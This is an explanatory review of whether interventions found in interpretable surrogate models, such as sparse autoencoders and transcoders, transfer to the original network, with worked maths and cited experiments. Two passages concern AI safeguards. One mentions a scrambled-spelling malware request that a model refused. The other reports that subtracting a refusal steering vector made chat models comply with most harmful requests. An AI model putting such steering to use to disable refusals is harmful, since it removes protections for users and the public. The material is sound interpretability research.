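# Do edits found in interpretable surrogate models work on the original neural network?

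## Surrogate models, interventions and what it means for an edit to transfer

A surrogate is a model trained to stand in for a neural network that is too hard to interpret directly. Researchers use surrogates in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. A researcher trains the surrogate on the original model's internal activity, finds a component that seems responsible for some behaviour, and makes the corresponding change inside the original model. If the change has the effect the researcher predicted from the surrogate, the edit has transferred.

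In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied in this way how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=". Their surrogate contained two largely separate lines of computation, one for the last digit of the sum and one for its rough size. When they suppressed the components for a number ending in 6 inside the original model, it output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9+9. When they suppressed the components for the 9, the model output 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, with the 2 coming from 6+6. Both results fit the prediction of two separate lines, but only the first fit the more detailed explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

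### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point, the attention pattern, and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

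MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Because every step only adds, the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additivity as central because it lets a researcher separate out one component's contribution. Transformers also rescale the vector before reading it, which is called normalisation.

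After the last layer, the model turns the final vector r into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logit for token t is the dot product r · u(t), where u(t) is a fixed vector for that token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model's preference for token t over token s, measured as a difference of log-probabilities, is r · (u(t) − u(s)), so an edit that moves r by Δr changes that preference by exactly Δr · (u(t) − u(s)). Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that a large change to r at right angles to u(t) − u(s) therefore has no effect on this preference, while a small change along u(t) − u(s) can have a substantial effect.

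### Why people build surrogates

Early work tried to interpret individual neurons, but most turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, are also polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for every concept. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a direction in activation space is often a better unit of analysis than a single neuron, and the surrogates below are ways of finding such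 directions.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A surrogate supplies the parts, and transferring an edit to the original network is one way to test the descriptions.

### What each surrogate learns to match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h from one place in the original model and rebuilds it from a small number of learned units called features. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder writes the active features back as a vector:

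a = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D a + c

There are usually many more features than dimensions in h, but only a few are active on any one input. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where the first term penalises bad rebuilding, the second penalises total activation, and λ sets the balance. Each feature has a row of E, which determines when it is active, and a column of D, which is the direction it writes. The part that the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. An SAE matches a state of the original model. It contains nothing about how the model produced that state.

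A transcoder keeps these formulas and changes the target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(h′) − TC(h′)‖², with TC(h′) the transcoder's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted a readable stand-in for the computation itself. With transcoders at two layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to the input of a later feature j, at the same token, is

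aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and eⱼ the later feature's encoder vector. Only aᵢ depends on the prompt. The bracket is a fixed connection strength that a researcher can compute from the weights. SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the MLP between them responds differently on each input. The new target did not make the features harder to read. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE.

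Training a separate transcoder for every layer gives a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each of which writes to its own layer only. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ collects contributions from every feature at or below it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

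Training minimises the sum over all layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², where y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, plus a sparsity penalty. A CLT can give a shorter description than PLTs because it can use one feature where they may need a chain of near-identical features across layers. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The drawbacks are that a CLT is large, since a network of L layers needs L(L+1)/2 decoders, and that it has connections the original model does not have.

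A probe is a much smaller object. It is a classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to read one property, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone:

p = g(w · h + b)

Here w is a learned direction and g turns the score into a prediction. The probe is trained to predict labels that people supply, and its training doesn't depend on how the original model uses h. High accuracy shows that h contains information about the label, but doesn't show whether later layers use it.

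### Replacement models and local replacement models

Researchers can use transcoders to build a substitute for the whole network, called a replacement model. It uses the CLT's prediction in place of every MLP output, runs attention as usual, and produces its own logits from a prompt. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives inputs that earlier substitutions have distorted, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, using a set of prompts from which they had removed the easy ones. In the best case they report, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half the prompts.

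They therefore do most of their analysis on a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors, and the error ε = y − ŷ between the true MLP output y and the CLT's prediction ŷ at every layer and position. In the replacement model, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and add ε back as a constant. Each layer's MLP output is then ŷ + ε = y, so all activations and logits match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

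This agreement follows from arithmetic, so it isn't evidence for the features. A dictionary of random vectors would also achieve it, because ε would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere, and an edit moves the activations away from that point.

The construction leaves only one nonlinearity, the threshold at which each feature switches on, so a researcher can write the input to any feature as a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The attribution graph displays these sums, and each edge serves as a prediction of what happens downstream if the source feature changes. The frozen values limit these predictions. Barez and colleagues note that if an edit would shift the normalisation factors in the original model, the frozen values no longer describe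 the edited state.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to internal activations while a model runs. Ablation removes something. For a dictionary feature it means setting aᵢ to zero, which takes aᵢdᵢ out of the rebuilt vector. For a probe it means deleting the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering instead adds a direction, h̃ = h + αv, where α is the steering strength and v may be a feature's decoder vector, a probe's weight vector, or the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers also steer by multiplying a feature's activation by a factor. The addition experiment used −1, which negates each feature's original value and so goes further than ablation.

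Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Typically the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version with some crucial word changed, then repeats the corrupted run with the clean activation pasted in at one site. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores the result as

(g(patched) − g(corrupted)) / (g(clean) − g(corrupted))

where g is some measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 counts as the nearer end. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour completely. The pasted value is one that the original model itself produced, whereas steering can create activations that no prompt would.

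### The formal statement of transfer

Take an input x and an edit e to the surrogate S. Let t(e) be the translation of e, meaning the corresponding change to activations in the original model M. Write M(x) for the original's output and M(x; t(e)) for its output under the edit, and likewise for S. The edit transfers on x if

M(x; t(e)) − M(x) ≈ S(x; e) − S(x)

Comparing the changes in output, rather than the edited outputs themselves, avoids attributing to the edit a mismatch between the two models that existed before it. A local replacement model has the same unedited output as the original network, so the two comparisons are equivalent.

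The condition extends from outputs to internal states, and there it needs a second map. Asiaee, who draws on causal abstraction (the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one), writes τ for the map from states of the original model to the surrogate's variables. For an SAE, τ is the encoder. Two routes then lead from an ordinary run of the original model to an edited state in the surrogate's terms:

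- **Translate then edit.** Read the original's activations into the surrogate's variables with τ, apply e there, and let the surrogate compute the consequences.
- **Edit then translate.** Apply t(e) inside the original model, let the original compute the consequences, and read the resulting state with τ.

If the edit transfers, both routes arrive at about the same place.

A claim that edits transfer includes both the translation t and the range of edits. A sound surrogate will fail the test if t is badly chosen, and the failure alone does not show whether the surrogate or t was at fault. In one of Asiaee's set-ups, a random mask picks surrogate variables and swaps in their values from another input. Giving each variable a 10% chance of a swap tests mild edits, and a 50% chance tests much more severe ones, so the two fidelity scores measure transfer over different ranges of edits.

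The formula fits replacement models best, because researchers can compute S(x; e) for them. An SAE or a probe has no later layers, so researchers have to predict an edit's effect from the label given to a feature or direction. If a feature is labeled as representing French text, for example, removing it should make French less likely. These predictions are vaguer, and when one fails, the cause may be a wrong label.

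### Same outputs, same responses, same steps

People who call a surrogate faithful may mean that it gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs, that it responds to edits in the same way, or that it goes through the same internal steps. Transfer is the claim about edits, and matching outputs do not establish it. Two lines are enough to see why:

Original model: a = x, b = x, output = a

Surrogate: a = x, b = x, output = b

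The two agree on every possible input. If x is 3 and a is set to zero, however, the original outputs 0 and the surrogate still outputs 3. Somebody relying on the surrogate would conclude that they should edit b, but editing b does nothing to the original. No number of further test inputs would expose the mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to judging a CLT by its outputs, which cannot distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. The objection has force against the figure for matching next tokens, but less against perturbation experiments. Ameisen and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement under perturbation.

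Chlenski and colleagues found a similar gap when they used one whole language model as the surrogate for another. Across pairs drawn from eleven models, the models' confidence in their answers to yes/no reading questions agreed with a median r² of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect linear relation), but the effects of deleting a sentence from the prompt agreed at only 0.45. Even the 0.72 partly reflects both models knowing the correct answer. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. Deleting a sentence changes the input rather than an activation, so these results apply to feature edits only by analogy.

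A surrogate can respond to edits the same way as the original model but compute its output through different steps. Suppose the original model computes c = 2a and then outputs c, while the surrogate outputs a + a directly. Every edit to a has the same effect on the output in both, but the original also has an editable step, c, with no counterpart in the surrogate. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the output by editing a, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the model works. Checking whether the steps match requires examining the steps themselves, which is why Ameisen and colleagues check how an edit changes later features as well as the final logits.

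## How an edit to a surrogate feature is written into the original model

Nothing in the original model stores a feature's activation as a separate number. To change a feature, a researcher has to turn the change into a vector and add it to activations that the original model does compute. With an SAE this takes five steps:

1. Run the original model up to the layer where the SAE reads, and record the activation vector h.
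2. Apply the encoder to h to get the feature activations, including aᵢ, the one to edit.
3. Choose a new value aᵢ′. Zero removes the feature, and other values strengthen, weaken or reverse it.
4. Decode the difference by multiplying it by the feature's decoder vector, which gives (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)dᵢ.
5. Add this vector to h and let the original model compute the remaining layers.

The edited activation is therefore

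h̃ = h + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)dᵢ

The other features and the decoder's constant c cancel out. The SAE supplies only a direction and an amount, and the original model does all the later computation.

A transcoder reads from the input of an MLP layer and writes to its output. The researcher therefore computes aᵢ from the input, lets the original MLP produce its output y, and adds the decoded difference to y.

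### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

Another way to apply the edit is to change aᵢ, decode all the features together, and replace h with the result. Since h is the reconstruction ĥ plus the reconstruction error ε, this also deletes ε, which the researcher may not want.

Take an activation with two dimensions and an SAE with c = 0. The first feature has decoder vector (1, 0) and activation 2. The second has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1. The error is (0.1, −0.2). Then

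ĥ = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

h = ĥ + ε = (2.7, 0.6)

Removing the first feature gives

error kept: (2.7, 0.6) − 2(1, 0) = (0.7, 0.6)

error dropped: 1(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the model's preference between two tokens depends only on the second coordinate. The first feature writes nothing there, so removing it should not change the preference. If the researcher keeps the error ε, the coordinate stays at 0.6 and the preference is unchanged. If the researcher drops ε, the coordinate rises to 0.8, and a researcher who compares this run with the unedited one would attribute to the first feature an effect caused by dropping ε.

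One remedy is to compare two substituted runs, one with the edited reconstruction (0.6, 0.8) and one with the unedited reconstruction (2.6, 0.8). These reconstructions differ by exactly 2(1, 0). But neither run uses the intact model, and because later layers are nonlinear, the same change can have a different effect there.

Real dictionaries have reconstruction errors large enough to matter. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They keep the error when they edit the original model.

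Keeping the error also has a drawback, because ε may contain part of what the researcher wants to remove. In the example, the edited vector (0.7, 0.6) still has a component of 0.7 along the first feature's direction. Of that 0.7, 0.6 comes from the second feature, whose direction overlaps with the first, and 0.1 comes from the error. Removing the whole component, as researchers do with a probe's direction, would give (0, 0.6). Ablating a feature subtracts only the dictionary's estimate of that feature's contribution, so it can leave a component along the feature's direction.

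Sometimes the error contains most of the relevant computation. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so there were hardly any features there to edit. In their part of a joint August 2025 overview of circuit research, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen also reported that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

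### Features that write to several layers

A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so an edit to it produces several vectors. Simply adding each vector as the original model reaches its layer can count the feature's effect twice, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid this method. In the original model, the vector added at an earlier layer may itself cause the change that a later layer's vector represents.

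A small example with single numbers in place of vectors shows the problem. In the original model, the first MLP writes 2. The second MLP reads this and also writes 2, for a total of 4. A CLT can describe both outputs with one feature, with an activation of 2 and a decoder weight of 1 at each layer. Removing the feature should bring the total to 0. If the researcher subtracts 2 at the first layer, the first MLP's output becomes 0. The second MLP now reads 0 and writes 0 without any further edit. Subtracting 2 at the second layer as well makes its output −2, so the total is −2. With more layers, the overshoot can grow.

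The solution that Ameisen and colleagues mainly use is constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate the edited MLP outputs for that range once, from the unedited run:

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)dᵢ(ℓ)

Here y(ℓ) is the original MLP output at layer ℓ and dᵢ(ℓ) is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. The method then clamps each output to y′(ℓ), replacing whatever the MLP would have computed in the edited run. In the example, both outputs become 2 − 2 = 0, so the total is correctly 0. After the range, the MLPs run normally.

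Choosing where to end the range is difficult. If it extends to the last layer, the researcher has fixed every MLP output in advance and learns nothing about how the MLPs respond. In the example, clamping both layers gives 0 regardless of what the second MLP would have done. Clamping only the first layer also gives 0, but because the second MLP depends on the first. If the second MLP had instead computed its 2 directly from the prompt, the total would have been 2, and the researcher would have seen that the CLT was wrong. A short range is therefore a better test, but it leaves out whatever the feature writes directly to later layers, so it may understate the feature's full effect.

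Clamping also blocks knock-on effects within the range. If a researcher edits a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 may change, but that change can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 because they are already fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues use this property in an experiment on acronyms. Their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layers 13 and beyond that promote "A", "DA" and "DAG". The researchers suppressed the "Analytics" features over ranges that began at layer 1 and ended at different layers. If the graph is right, the effect on "DAG" should level off before the end of the range reaches layer 13 and then shrink, because a range that covers the intermediate features stops them from passing the change on.

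In most of their experiments, however, they tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes a positive result easier to get than if they had chosen the range beforehand.

Iterative patching lets features inside the patched range of layers respond to the edit. After editing a feature at layer 1, the researcher decodes the result, encodes the changed activations at layer 2 to get new feature values, decodes those, and so on. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting residual stream into the original model. That residual stream includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the surrogate computes them, so they aren't evidence that the original model would respond in the same way. Repeated encoding and decoding can also let errors build up from layer to layer. For both reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching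 for checking an attribution graph.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns both when they build an attribution graph and when they test it in the original model. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern A. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it writes.

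Let v stand for what the head would write from each position, so that its output is the weighted sum Av, and let primes mark values after an edit. The head's output changes by

A′v′ − Av = A(v′ − v) + (A′ − A)v′

The first term is the change in what the head carries, and the second is the change in where it attends. Freezing attention sets A′ equal to A, which removes the second term from both the graph and the experiment. The two can therefore agree perfectly even though both omit the change in where the head attends.

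This matters a lot for induction, in which a model continues a repeated phrase the way it went before. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph from Ameisen and colleagues connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". An edit that erased this information from the "Sally" token would not change a frozen attention pattern, so the heads would still copy "Sally".

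Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made this edit with the relevant heads free to respond. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so they could write it as a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key features, plus bias and error terms. The terms led them to features on the "Sally" token for the name of an aunt or uncle. They changed these features only in the QK circuits of the heads that did most to carry the name forward, roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they removed the features there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

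They suspect they had to edit so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not editing, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. So freezing attention can also make an edit look more powerful than it is, because it prevents the rest of the model from compensating.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The original attribution graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to options with active "correct answer" features. They changed the model's answer by weakening these features on option B and strengthening them on A or C, again only for the keys.

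For some edits, though, frozen attention loses little. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied refusal steering in three chat models. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and added or subtracted this vector at one layer and every token position. Subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

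To isolate the QK circuit, they ran the model twice for every token it generated. The first run had no steering, and they saved its attention patterns. In the second run, they steered the model but forced every layer to use the saved patterns. They froze the value vectors in the same way, which blocks the OV circuit. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each steered model complied.

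| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with nothing frozen | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| Attention patterns frozen | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Attention values frozen | 6% | 25% | 33% |

Freezing the patterns weakened steering by 8.83% and freezing the values weakened it by 64%, averaged over the three models and over both harmful and harmless prompts. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to the MLPs to remove its direct effect on them, steering weakened by about 45%.

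Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that frozen attention is a reasonable approximation for refusal steering. Part of the reason may be that they added the same vector at every position. This shifts every key by roughly the same amount, so for a given query it adds roughly the same number to every score, and adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax output. (The shifts are only roughly equal because of normalisation and the way models encode position, and the vector also changes the queries.) Kamath and colleagues edited features on particular tokens, which can raise the score of one position above another. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one concept, at one layer in each model, using a difference of averages rather than a dictionary feature. Their result does not show that the approximation holds for tasks like induction, where the answer depends on which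 token the model attends to.

### Why direct edges are almost bound to pass

Freezing attention also affects what counts as evidence for an attribution graph. Suppose the graph has a direct edge from feature A to a later feature B. The edge's strength is A's activation multiplied by w, the connection weight between the two features, which here also includes paths through the frozen attention layers.

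Now suppose a researcher tests this edge in the original model by changing A's activation by Δa, with the MLP outputs clamped up to B's layer. The residual stream only adds. Attention with a fixed pattern is linear, and the MLPs cannot respond. If normalisation also stays fixed, B's input must change by

Δa × w

Measuring how an edit to feature A changes feature B's input directly through the residual stream only recalculates a number already in the graph. For example, suppose A's decoder vector is (1, 0) and B's encoder vector is (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 0.5, so lowering A's activation by 2 lowers B's input by 1 in both the graph and the original model. The same would happen with two random vectors that represent nothing.

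Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in such experiments. "Nearly" covers cases in which the clamped range ends before B's layer, so some MLPs between A and B can still respond.

Suppose that, according to the graph, A excites B, B excites C, and C makes token X more likely. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so the informative part of the test is whether C falls too. That depends on the original MLP at B's layer, which contains neurons but no unit corresponding to B. The surrogate predicts that removing whatever activates B from this MLP's input will also remove what B writes from its output. This prediction can fail, because the MLP could respond differently. For the test to work fully, the clamped range has to end before B's layer. Otherwise the experiment holds some or all of B's output in place.

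Even then, the researcher measures C with the surrogate's own encoder. The probability of token X is a more independent measure, because the original model calculates it without the dictionary. In the acronym experiment, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the later features that promote "DA". In the graph, "Digital" connects to the "DA" features through features that promote "D". The weakening of the "DA" features is therefore evidence about a knock-on effect, whereas weakening of the "D" features alone would be close to automatic.

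### Edits in circuit-tracer

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of that name for building and testing attribution graphs. The library loads a language model together with its transcoders. To edit a feature, the user specifies its layer, token position, index and new value. For instance, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library then returns the edited model's logits and new feature activations.

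The library uses iterative patching by default, but it also offers constrained patching and a mode for direct effects only. Ameisen and colleagues recommend constrained patching for testing an attribution graph, so a user who wants to follow their method has to select it explicitly.

Hanna and colleagues wrote edits to surrogate features into Gemma-2 (2B), an open model from Google. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 44%. The attribution graph for this prompt contained features for Texas, and they found features for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. At the position of "Dallas", they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

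This edit was applied over layers 16 to 21, a range chosen because all the edited features could have an effect by then. The model has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the last four MLPs could change in response. The edit was at "Dallas" and the answer came at the end of the prompt, so attention still had to carry the change between them. The result is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital, but weaker evidence about the individual steps in the graph, because many of them lie inside the clamped range.

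The library can also repeat an edit while the model generates text. In a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Hanna and colleagues set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values at every position except the start-of-text marker. The model then continued in English instead of Spanish.

The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* now lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters. These transcoders replace only MLP layers, so the tool's graphs still treat attention patterns as fixed. The research group OpenMOSS has since built what it calls complete replacement models, which add interpretable units for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can use these to produce graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include the pairs of query and key features that make an attention unit attend to a particular token.

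## How closely the original model follows the surrogate's predictions

The simplest test of a surrogate measures how often the replacement model picks the same next token as the original, with no edits or error corrections. The rate of about 50% mentioned earlier is for a CLT with 10 million features, the largest that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model. Larger CLTs matched the original more often than smaller ones, and CLTs matched it more often than PLTs.

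The 50% figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only next tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit makes the test harder. If the original model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 50% and 30%, the log of their ratio is about 0.5, so an error of 1 in the log ratio can reverse their order. If the probabilities are 99% and 0.5%, the log ratio is 5.3 and the same error doesn't change the order. Keeping only correct predictions probably makes the test a little easier, because the replacement model can match the original by getting the answer right. Barez and colleagues cite the 50% as a share of Pile prompts without mentioning the filter. The rate would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which contains many easy tokens.

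In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher match rates. They studied how Qwen-3 models run a chatbot's memory system, which has three operations: extracting facts from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact (Manage), and answering questions from the store (Read). With PLTs in place of the MLPs, the top token matched the original model's on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3% for those with 4 and 8 billion. They used 50 prompts per operation, so each model had only two or four mismatches out of 150.

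These prompts all ended partway through a fixed template, and for Manage only four words could sensibly come next. The difference between 50% and 98.7% is therefore very weak evidence about which transcoders are better. Mao and colleagues also don't make clear whether they added the error terms back when they took the measurement. If they did, near-perfect agreement would follow from arithmetic.

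A high match rate also doesn't guarantee that ablating the surrogate's features will have any effect. For each operation, Mao and colleagues ablated the ten features that recurred most often in the attribution graphs and compared the change in the top token's probability with the change from ablating random features in the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.259 for Manage, but 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read, and they couldn't distinguish the last two from zero. They argue that the 98.7% match rules out poor transcoders as the explanation, and conclude that a model this small has no detectable circuit for handling content. Their conclusion may be right, but the match rate can't rule out poor transcoders, because a surrogate can produce the right token from the wrong features.

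Improving the match does not necessarily improve the attribution graphs either. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, the share of influence in the graph that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

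### Ranking the effects of ablations

A more direct test asks whether an attribution graph can identify the ablations that will matter most. Ameisen and colleagues first turn the graph into a table of influences. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

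B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on.

Suppose feature Z receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y, and half of Y's input comes from X. By absolute value, the shares entering Z are 0.75 and 0.25, so the influence of X on Z is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. But the two paths partly cancel. Removing X takes away 3 directly and also halves Y, which gives back 0.5. The net change is 2.5, or 0.625 of the total absolute input. Influence therefore measures how much one feature is involved in another, but does not predict whether an ablation will raise or lower the later feature.

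On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each ablation changed the original model's output distribution. A feature's influence on the output in the graph predicted these changes better than its direct edges alone, which predicted them better than its activation.

They then ablated one feature in each pair and recorded how much the other's activation changed, as a fraction of its original value. The average Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings, with 1 meaning that they are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. If the scatter is bell-shaped, 0.72 means roughly that using the graph to pick the larger of two effects would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

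Part of this agreement was almost automatic because Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching over the ablated feature's layer and the next two. For targets in those layers, the experiment mostly recalculates the graph's own edges. Targets in later layers are the real test of the graph's predictions, but the average combines them with the earlier ones.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test under freer conditions on FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that generates images from text. FLUX starts from random noise and removes it in four steps. Its early blocks keep separate residual streams for the prompt and the image, which exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream's MLP in the first 16 blocks and built 86 graphs, each explaining the activation of one feature.

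They took the 30 most influential features from each graph. They ablated each one by subtracting its decoded contribution from the original MLP's output at one position, and let the rest of the model change in response. They then measured the change in the input to each of the other 29 features, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues, image features | Mazur and colleagues, text features |
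|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 20 | 51 | 35 |
| Features ablated | All in the graph | 30 most influential | 30 most influential |
| Attention patterns | Frozen | Free | Free |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Across graphs, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features and from 0.32 to 0.73 for text features. The graphs came from the same paper's case studies, so they aren't a random sample, although nobody selected the pairs within each graph by hand.

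Pearson correlations, which are calculated from the values themselves and give large ones more weight, were higher, at 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. They were higher because the graphs predict the few strongest effects well, as the scatter plots show. Among weak and middling effects, pairs with the same predicted influence can differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. The predictions are therefore most accurate for a researcher who follows only the strongest paths in a graph.

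Mazur and colleagues also measured how much of each target feature's input came from features in the graph. The share was 84% for text targets and 46% for image targets, with much of the rest coming from error nodes. Yet the text graphs ranked ablation effects less accurately than the image graphs did, so a graph can account for more of a target's input and still be worse at predicting what an edit will do.

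### How agreement changes over later layers

Rankings ignore the size of an effect and most of its detail. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the full changes in activations. They applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. They tried adding random directions, adding the encoder vector of a feature, and changing a feature in an earlier layer, which they consider the most realistic of the three. At each later layer they subtracted the unperturbed activations, which leaves a change Δo in the original and a change Δs in the surrogate. They then compared the two changes by

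cosine similarity = (Δo · Δs) / (‖Δo‖ ‖Δs‖)

normalised error = ‖Δs − Δo‖² / ‖Δo‖²

Cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors with several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value is well above chance. The normalised error also depends on length. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so any higher error is worse than that baseline.

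One layer after the perturbation, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These two numbers fit together. If c is the cosine and k is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one, then

normalised error = 1 + k² − 2kc

With c = 0.8 and k = 1, the error is 0.4. At this distance, the surrogate predicts the size of the change about correctly, and most of the error comes from the predicted direction.

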